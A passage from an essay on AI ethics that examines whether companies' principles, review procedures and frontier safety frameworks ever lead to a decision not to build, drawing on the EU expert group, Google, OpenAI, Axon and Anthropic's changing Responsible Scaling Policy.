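Seven statements are a small sample, and Greene did the initial coding alone. His two coauthors checked the themes, but they did not report how often independent readers would assign the same codes. The sample ends in May 2018, a month before Google published its principles.

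Greene and colleagues chose statements that endorsed ethical design, so they were likely to find a preoccupation with design. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Including that letter would have added "not building" to the themes. People in the field did demand prohibitions in this period, but they could do so in campaigns and leave them out of general statements of principles.

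Green relied on this study, so his similar verdict on technology ethics as a whole does little to confirm it independently. Drafting histories are better evidence of whether authors forgot to consider prohibitions. In the two cases that follow, someone removed prohibitions that someone else had written.

### Red lines in the European guidelines

Metzinger's complaint about the European Commission's 2019 guidelines has support beyond his own account. For *No red lines*, an article published by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members of the expert group. Metzinger told them that he had worked on the red lines with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. The two ran workshops and proposed red lines that covered, among other things, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, AI systems that hide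 what they are, and research on autonomous weapons. The final version doesn't use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". It lists several of these topics as "critical concerns" and asks developers to weigh and document their trade-offs.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Digitaleurope's members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 experts represented companies or their associations, and ten represented consumer protection and civil rights organisations. Access Now also had a seat, and one of its analysts said it had pushed for red lines, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*.

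But Bergmann, who worked for a company himself, had helped to draft the red lines, and lobbying does not explain every deletion. A section on long-term risks, such as machines that become conscious or independent of people, shrank to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed, apparently because they thought it went too far.

There is also a respectable case for removing the red lines. An unelected group writing voluntary guidelines has little authority to decide what Europeans may not build, whereas parliaments do have that authority. Metzinger himself wanted binding rules with democratic legitimacy, and the AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring. But if this had been the industry's reason, its representatives would probably have welcomed legislation, and Pachl reported that Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter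 laws.

In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger noted that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines, but that there could be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-offs. The published guidelines add that in such situations the work "should not proceed in that form". A developer who follows them can therefore still conclude against deployment, although "in that form" leaves room for another version. The larger effect of removing the red lines is to shift the burden of proof to objectors. A red line against scoring citizens would make it unnecessary to examine each scoring system, but without one, an objector has to show, case by case, that no trade-off is acceptable, usually to the people who want to build the system. *Against Ethical AI* (2019), which takes these guidelines as its starting point, warns that writing guidelines can dilute people's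 rights in practice.

Another adviser to the Commission, Christiane Woopen, had raised the problem earlier. She chaired the Commission's standing ethics group and wrote to the Commission's president about early drafts in early 2019. *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (Research Professional News, 2019) reported that she warned of an approach that "appears to assume technological mastery to be an end in itself".

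Metzinger was not proud of the result but still called it the best in the world on the subject, in an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He also told Klöver and Fanta that without a global agreement that included China and the United States, research would move to wherever it had free rein. He used this claim about replaceability to argue for extending the standards to other countries, whereas others use such claims to argue for giving up on them.

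### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google's prohibitions followed a protest by its staff. In 2018 journalists revealed that the company was helping the US Department of Defense develop software to analyse drone footage. The programme, Project Maven, was part of a $7.4 billion investment in AI and, as Green notes, gave Google a chance to win billions of dollars in later defence contracts. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and some resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its AI principles.

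After seven objectives for good AI came four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The list restricted Google less than it appeared to. The first item let Google proceed with risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The words "principal purpose" left room for software that merely helps soldiers find a target. Google also said it would continue to work with the military in areas including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Even so, the list seems to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon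 cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

In February 2025 Google replaced these principles with a new set that has no such list. In a company blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. They also described a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should win it. They concluded that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

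The point about general-purpose technology is partly right. A company can decline to sell a finished surveillance system, but one that sells a language model cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it. It can still forbid particular uses in its terms of service and refuse to build a weapon itself. The argument from competition is a reason to supply democratic governments with military AI, but someone who accepts it could keep the promise against surveillance that violates international norms.

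Manyika and Hassabis argue that democracies ought to lead, not that military AI will arrive whatever Google does. They therefore at least answer the question of whether to build, and readers can dispute their answer. The new principles also keep a general test, that Google develops and deploys AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google could decide under this test not to build something. But Google does the weighing itself, and employees who object to another project like Maven can no longer cite a line in the principles as a promise the company has broken.

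### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI was founded partly on the claim that AI was inevitable. In an early email quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Sam Altman reasoned that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Yet the charter OpenAI published in April 2018 makes an unusually specific promise of restraint on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

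OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Greene and colleagues quote part of this passage, but they present it as a plan to collaborate and do not mention OpenAI's promise to stop competing. They therefore overlooked a developer's commitment to give up its own project. The promise does fit their wider argument, because if OpenAI kept it, somebody would still build AGI. OpenAI accepted that it might not build AGI itself, but did not consider whether anyone should.

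The clause also reverses the usual argument from replaceability, in which "someone else will do it" is an excuse for going ahead. Here a competent replacement is a reason to step aside, as in Parfit's mining example. But OpenAI would have to judge a rival both trustworthy and close to success, even though either judgment could lose it the business.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not contain the clause. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The evidence does not establish this, because Altman neither repeals nor mentions the clause, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But that month OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles, which do not include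 stepping aside. Altman gave no reason for omitting the clause, although he promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change.

The new statement does allow for a pause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Such a pause could cover the whole industry, which the charter's clause could not, but Altman did not say what would trigger it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and, in the same opening passage, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limit on capability is a decision not to build something, so OpenAI's leaders have not completely ruled out such a decision.

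In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was unsure how the model would affect society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. He may well be right about GPT-2, which is weak by current standards, but one false alarm about a weak model is little evidence about when to withhold a strong one. The lesson he drew also concerns how to release models rather than whether to release them.

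### Whether principles are useless, and whether they must cover "whether"

*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that restoring the missing prohibitions would achieve much. Munn calls AI principles meaningless, because companies can define words such as "fairness" to suit products they have already planned. He calls them isolated, because the people expected to apply them were trained in university courses, and work in an industry, that largely ignore ethics. He also calls them toothless, because nobody is penalized for breaking them. He cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which telling software developers to consider a professional code of ethics made no discernible difference. In interviews at five companies, everyone agreed that ethics was important but said their development practices did not take it into account.

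This is discouraging evidence about developers, but developers rarely decide whether a product should exist. We can't infer from it how a board would respond to an explicit prohibition that the company had publicly announced. The Pentagon contract is some evidence that a board might take one seriously, and Digitaleurope's reported effort to delete the words "red lines" from a voluntary document suggests that its members thought such words could have some effect.

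Defenders of guidelines have good replies to Munn on other points. Some vagueness is deliberate. If a trait is more common in one group than in another and a system cannot predict it perfectly, the system cannot satisfy every sensible definition of fairness at once. A guideline may reasonably leave the choice of definition to developers if they must explain it. Some guidelines already include dozens of detailed requirements for each stage of development. And a lack of penalties is a reason to add enforcement, through law or certification, rather than discard the guidelines. Under Europe's CE mark, for example, manufacturers certify many products themselves, and the authorities can act against those that do so falsely.

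Much of this dispute, though, is about whether guidelines change how people build AI. A guideline could contain seventy precise, enforceable requirements on privacy, bias and oversight and still never lead a developer to abandon a system. Precise requirements do make it easier to reject a system, provided that vendors may not sell a product that fails them. Almost any vendor of hiring software can claim to have "promoted fairness", but it can fail a requirement that error rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points.

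Not every statement of AI principles needs to settle whether to deploy a system. A fire code doesn't have to consider whether a town needs another nightclub, because the council can consider that when someone applies for permission. This division of labour works if somebody else does make the decision and can refuse. But a company that publishes AI principles is often the only body that decides whether to release its product. If its principles cover only how to deploy, the company either decides whether to deploy out of public view or never considers the question. Principles limited to how to deploy could at least state who decides whether to deploy, and warn that following them does not amount to approval.

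## How company review procedures keep "no" from being the result

Companies often use an internal review to decide whether to release a product. Suppose a vendor of hiring software wants to add emotion scores, so that employers in countries that allow them can see how enthusiastic each applicant looked on video. A product team builds the feature, someone fills in an ethics form, a specialist comments, and an executive approves the launch. At any of these stages, someone could conclude that the vendor should not sell emotion scores at all.

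Nobody outside the industry knows how often company reviews end in refusal. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) points out that companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch, and *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) notes that researchers have seldom studied decisions made before deployment. Most of the evidence comes from the review forms and the people who work with them, so it can show what makes refusal difficult but not how rare it is.

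### Reviews that start late

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics and responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams often consulted these specialists near the end of development, for example when a model was trained but not yet in use. By then, executives had set a launch date with investors' expectations in mind, and the product manager controlled the staff time for any fixes. Specialists had better experiences with teams that consulted them at the design stage, when their suggestions could still change a product's direction.

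Some products never reach a specialist. One director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that small teams could not audit every product. His point about capacity was fair, but he also described the company as well managed and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

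Refusal gets harder as work proceeds. A vendor can drop emotion scores after a single meeting in the first month, but by the eleventh, dropping them means writing off most of a year's work and disappointing customers who have seen a demonstration. The manager who spent the money will have to explain the loss, even though that money is gone whether or not the vendor launches and so shouldn't affect the decision. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, a study of AI in US government agencies. Teams leave discussion of technical limits until late in a project, when they have invested in an idea and may be reluctant to explore others.

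Early reviews have the opposite weakness because, as in Collingridge's problem, people know little about a product's effects before it exists. The vendor can't measure error rates until it has a model, but it can ask in the first week whether a face on video reveals anything about how someone will work, because the answer doesn't depend on its code. An early review therefore suits objections to a product's purpose better than objections to its performance, and a company that holds only a late review will hear mostly about performance.

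### The questions on the form

The vendor can choose from dozens of published toolkits when it designs its form. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined what toolkit designers imagined ethical work to be. In May and June 2021 they searched Google and earlier research papers and found 57 candidates. Aiming for variety, they kept 27 that offered practical guidance and showed some sign of use. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27. They ranged from open-source code for measuring bias to worksheets, checklists and decks of cards. Each researcher read a third of the toolkits closely, and together they grouped examples into themes.

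They found that most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when the documentation said fairness was also a social problem. Many advised teams to consult the people a system would affect, but gave little guidance on how. The toolkits treated those people as sources of information and gave them no power over the design. If an applicant told our vendor that nobody should score faces, the team could record the comment as feedback and carry on.

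The results a review form can record matter as much as its questions. Audit-AI, one of the toolkits, tests hiring models for discriminatory patterns using standards from US employment regulators. If a model fails, the engineers have a gap to close; otherwise it passes. IDEO, a design company, came closer to allowing a refusal with a set of cards that encouraged any team member to raise a "Pause flag" if a feature "does not feel human-centered". But a junior designer who raises the flag needs a manager who will honour it. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, included resources to help workers organise and gain the power to insist. Another, from the company integrate.ai, left executives to "arbitrate stalemates".

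Wong and colleagues did not count how many toolkits could lead a team to abandon a product. They also picked their sample for variety, so its proportions are weak evidence about toolkits in general. Kawakami and colleagues address the question more directly, writing that most toolkits assume "the decision to develop a particular AI system has already been made". This is their judgment from reviewing earlier work, not a measurement.

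In their own research, they worked for eight months with 32 people from four public agencies and three community advocacy groups to draw up 132 questions for deciding whether an AI project should go ahead. Participants considered these questions critical but said that people did not currently discuss them proactively or deliberately. We would expect this if the decision to build usually came before the ethics process, although agencies may differ from companies in this respect.

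A company can reasonably use a tool that only measures error rates, as long as it doesn't treat that measurement as the whole review.

### A fair and accountable way to kill old people

*A Mulching Proposal*, a satire by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019), takes such a review to an extreme. An imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, plans to solve population ageing and food shortages by turning old people into slurry. Its software searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties. A second program picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. Focus groups dislike the idea, so the company asks researchers to assess the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, three criteria then standard in research on algorithms.

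The researchers begin with fairness, testing the software on 900 photographs of employees and relatives, who have consented through their employment contracts. It selects 44.6 per cent of cisgender white men, 11.2 per cent of cisgender African-American women, and 0.8 per cent of Native American trans women. The engineers respond by adding data on 3,000 more people, after which the rates across all thirty groups range from 41.2 to 56.9 per cent. The rate for cisgender white men has not changed, so the company has made its software fairer by selecting far more of everyone else. The average across the groups, counting each equally, has risen from about 9 per cent to about 50.

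For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to dispute the selection and connects anyone who does to a human operator. Relatives later receive the serial numbers of the food products and have 30 days to appeal. If the company made a mistake, it offers them another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the data behind the decision, and a public website lets people try the model on their own photographs.

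A victim can tell the operator that the software has misjudged their age or their usefulness to society. Someone who really is old and lonely has no grounds for appeal, because the procedure offers no way to object that the company should not be killing anyone.

One counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to refute the claim that a system is ethical whenever it is fair, accountable and transparent. The satire is not evidence that real reviewers would approve anything so monstrous, or of how often they approve milder harms. Any company lawyer would stop this project. Defenders of the criteria could call the ten-second appeal a caricature of accountability, but allowing ten months would be no better if victims could still dispute only their classification. A stronger defence is that few people thought the three criteria were all of ethics, and many lists of principles also include avoiding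 harm. That is true, but somebody then has to judge whether a product does too much harm to release, and nobody at the imaginary company has that job.

The satire is also less convincing for products whose purpose is uncontroversial. If a company makes software that captions videos for deaf viewers, a review may mostly need to discuss whether it works equally well for different accents.

Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) updated the joke in *Slurry-as-a-Service*, which satirizes pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI models reflect the values of different communities. An imaginary vendor lets each community choose the values by which the system selects its victims, then measures success by how closely the killings match local preferences. The narrators declare refusal "out of scope" because other researchers already study it. They conclude that, given "the inevitability of mulching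 systems at scale", the best they can do is diversify the victims. In a note written out of character, Hong and colleagues say they do not consider all alignment work evil. They argue that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it allows harmful systems to go ahead.

In fairness to the satirized method, it can produce a refusal. A community that opposed the killing could set its preferred rate at zero, and a system that matched its preferences would kill nobody. The narrators admit this could happen and say they never want it to, so it is the vendor who will not accept a refusal.

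### The people who would have to object

Our vendor may employ someone whose job is to raise such objections. Metcalf and colleagues called these employees "ethics owners" and interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most held a formal ethics role, and the rest had made ethics a personal mission. From these interviews and their own fieldwork in the industry, the researchers found that ethics owners worked within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: the most talented people should make the decisions, technology can solve social problems, and the market will reward the best solutions.

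The third belief limits refusal most directly. A senior leader in a research division said that a review must not be "a massive roadblock that adds no value", because without regulation people would skip it. An executive worried about following rules that competitors ignored. This is the replaceability argument applied to the review itself, because a company that takes time to ask whether to launch may lose customers to one that does not.

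Ali and colleagues found similar pressure in the metrics companies used to judge their staff. Many teams worked towards a "North Star" metric such as revenue or monthly users. An intern they call James had to look for proof that leaving a product unchanged would lose the company more money than adding friction to make it more responsible. He never saw evidence that strong. The company did not demand comparable proof that the product was harmless, so uncertainty always favoured leaving it unchanged.

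Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. James had three bosses in a three-month internship, and specialists who had spent months winning a product team's trust could suddenly lose those relationships. When Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams, it said it had moved individual workers into the teams building its products, according to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024). Such a move can bring specialists in earlier, which many of them want, but it can also leave them reporting to a manager with a launch target.

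Objecting also carried personal risks. One interviewee, Sam, said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky and not part of the normal process. Another, Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before or after a launch and had to tell a team to cancel its product, though he had no seniority or protection. Interviewees also thought that women and members of ethnic minorities faced such pressure more often.

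Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for these accounts, but many declined to talk because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. The accounts may therefore leave out some of the most frightened people, as well as satisfied employees whose successful refusals were company secrets.

The difficulty extends beyond ethics specialists and large technology companies. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 across five continents, including some at nonprofits and contractors. They asked software engineers to name their own ethical concerns instead of asking only about a principle such as fairness. Insecure jobs and company incentives limited what engineers could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. *It's about power* concludes that training people to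 spot ethical problems is not enough, because they also need the power, often collective, to act on them.

More recent evidence suggests that misgivings are common. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a paper by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. By IT Brew's account, most would also ignore a compromising situation at work. A developer can regret how a project turned out and still think it was worthwhile. Still, these answers give little support to the idea that developers stay silent because they have no doubts.

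### Axon's board and its missing veto

A company can bring in outsiders who have less to lose. According to Greene and colleagues, Axon, the Taser maker, created an ethics board of police officials and AI researchers in 2018 after some criticism. The board could give advice but had no veto.

At first, Axon followed its ethics board's advice. In 2019 the board recommended against using facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. A board without a veto can therefore get a company to refuse a technology if the company is willing to listen.

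Armed drones were a harder test. Axon had been discussing with the board a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and in spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against it. On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected, and the board objected publicly.

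Within days, nine members, a majority of the board, resigned, and Smith paused the project. Those who left said they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. Smith answered that he had wanted to start a public discussion of a possible solution to mass shootings, and that he regretted they had left before he could address their technical questions. His motive deserves some weight, because a drone that could stop a gunman without killing anyone would save lives. But the board had advised on a more modest plan, and Axon could announce a more ambitious one without its consent.

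The members' public protest seems to have achieved more than their vote, although press criticism came at the same time and outsiders cannot separate their effects. Axon later set up a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its earlier refusal to use facial recognition did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Axon had never promised to stay out of facial recognition permanently, and a six-year delay has some value, but the company kept the power to decide when the delay would end.

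Employees who dispute a company's decisions can lose their jobs, as happened to Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research and the team had not allowed enough time for review. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's treatment.

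The dispute was over a research paper, so it reveals little directly about how Google decided which products to launch. But many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, including some at other companies, mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risk they ran.

### Changing a product without contesting it

Many ethics specialists answer that they win changes precisely because they do not question whether the product should exist. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Instead, she told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." A specialist who opened every meeting by asking whether to cancel the product might soon stop being invited, and its users would lose any improvements she could have won.

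This approach can sometimes lead to a refusal. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described an ethical problem whose solution was not to use AI for the feature. Our vendor's specialist could likewise argue against emotion scoring because the scores do not predict good work and will annoy customers. One of the ethics owners in the study by Metcalf and colleagues had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic clients. Rejecting a client stops a sale but not the product, though that may be enough to protect the people the client would have harmed.

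Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) provide the most direct evidence for the specialists' case in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. They found that companies rarely opposed this work but neglected it when it competed with other interests. Appealing to business interests could help. Someone at a small hiring company said that it would make no profit unless it earned the trust of underserved communities and of small firms that could not risk using biased systems.

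Fear of bad publicity came up in every interview. Six participants found it useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures. But the same fear made one company hide its work on responsible AI, because any visible effort might attract criticism. A participant in manufacturing said that it was easy to get support for work on fairness and privacy, while accountability, transparency and effects on workers were "murkier". If that is typical, the cooperative approach works best for problems that engineers already know how to measure.

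The study cannot show that avoiding confrontation works better. Wang and colleagues looked for past successes and had no comparison group of employees who challenged products openly. They also studied what made companies give responsible AI more priority, which does not show that a particular harm became less likely. Participants most often named publicity and regulation, which come from outside the company, as the strongest influences.

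Green argues that the most notable improvements in technology have come from collective action by activists, workers, journalists and scholars. He writes that engineers who protest against a project often resign or are replaced while the company carries on. Both accounts may be right, since a specialist who wants a quiet change can point to a newspaper story that somebody else took risks to produce. If everyone inside and outside the company adopted the cooperative approach, there would be fewer such stories.

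A product can harm people and still meet every standard its maker cares about. If emotion scores did predict which applicants would tolerate poor conditions, employers might pay more for them, and the product's quality would be a reason to launch it. A specialist who had always presented ethics as a way to improve products would then have few arguments against the launch. The vendor could keep its cooperative specialist and give the power to refuse to someone else, who has no launch target and joins the review before the engineers start work.

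## Company safety frameworks: promises to stop and comparison with competitors

Before it has a product to defend, a company can also decide what would make it stop. Developers of the most capable AI models do this in frontier safety frameworks. These cover only severe dangers, such as biological weapons or AI that escapes human control, so they would not apply to our vendor's emotion scores. But unlike most statements of AI principles, the early frameworks included a condition under which the company would not go ahead.

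### How a promise to stop works

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy, from September 2023, as a set of "if-then" commitments. For biological weapons, they work roughly like this:

1. The company sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without extra protection. An example is the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon.
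2. The company tests new models to find out whether they have reached the threshold.
3. If a model has reached it, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back.

Some company safety frameworks have covered whether to deploy a model as well as how. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI used to say that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, most of which dates from December 2023, sets out to determine "when and how it is safe to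 proceed", which allows for the conclusion that it is not yet safe.

Such a promise can be useful even if it never stops a launch, because staff have a reason to finish a safeguard if they know the launch depends on it. Anthropic says this happened when its engineers developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The company put the standard into effect in May 2025. In its account of what the policy achieved, Anthropic cites better safeguards and rivals' adoption of similar policies, but does not mention cancelling a model.

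The tests worked less well. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In doubtful cases the company applied the stricter safeguards, which it could do because they existed. Without them, the same caution would have meant holding back a valuable model over a danger nobody had demonstrated, and many people in the company would have had reason to conclude that the threshold was still some way off.

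### From an emergency exception to a new default

Anthropic's policy has always included an exception for what competitors do, and the exception has grown. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help prevent it.

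In October 2024 the company replaced this with a broader clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The new clause no longer required the rival to be a bad actor or catastrophe to be imminent. Instead of consulting governments first, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation.

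Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in February 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now starts from a lower level of protection and will adopt the stronger safeguards only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections but moved more demanding ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

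Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this structure and explains why. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. By this reasoning, restraint would be worse than futile because it would make the world less safe.

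In February Anthropic had also argued that a company acting alone might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Under an if-then promise, a company that lacks a required safeguard must stop, even if nobody can build that safeguard. The argument therefore explains why Anthropic might have had to stop, but does not justify continuing. To show that stopping would be a mistake, Anthropic needs the argument about competitors.

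Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. They disliked the change at first, mainly because under the old promise, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to the company's reputation. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. They write that a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment "will not trigger the same reaction".

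Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view by comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, which would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because it is more honest, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

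A company's honesty about its plans has some value, particularly to governments that might otherwise rely on a promise nobody will keep. But predicting that a company will break its promise does not release the company from it, as with Arabella and her train ticket. Whether Anthropic was right to drop the promise depends on whether pausing would have done more harm than good.

### What Anthropic still promises

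The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic considers a model's absolute risk significant, it must say so, even if the model adds only limited risk beyond what other developers' models already pose. Readers can therefore learn that Anthropic thinks a model is dangerous, which a comparison with rivals alone might have hidden.

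Anthropic may still use such a comparison to justify going ahead. It defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on this argument, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its judgment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk is a major part of the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

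The word "unavoidably" in the definition matters because a rival's risks are unavoidable for Anthropic only if nothing Anthropic does would change them. The rival could make the same claim about Anthropic's risks. Each would then count the other's risks as part of the background, although the two could avoid both by stopping together. Read strictly, the definition guards against this, because Anthropic may not count risks that its own restraint would prevent. But the topics Anthropic must cover do not include how competitors would respond if it held a model back. A paragraph on that in each Risk Report would test the assumption on which the argument depends.

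Anthropic has also made commitments for three situations involving competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Broadly, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has doubled the pace of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
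|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, until it does |
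| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is level with a competitor that has weak safeguards, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. This is the most troubling situation. It is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners, and Anthropic uses it to explain why it changed the policy.

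*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US financial regulators it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading US developers as "rarely more than a few months apart", so it would be hard for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lasting lead. The announcement fits one argument for the new policy, that a company would more readily admit to reaching a threshold if the admission did not force it to stop. It also shows the effect of losing the requirement to stop, since crossing the highest threshold now leads mainly to more security work, monitoring and reporting.

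In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its commitments about competitors do not prevent it from holding a model back in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It held a model back that November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

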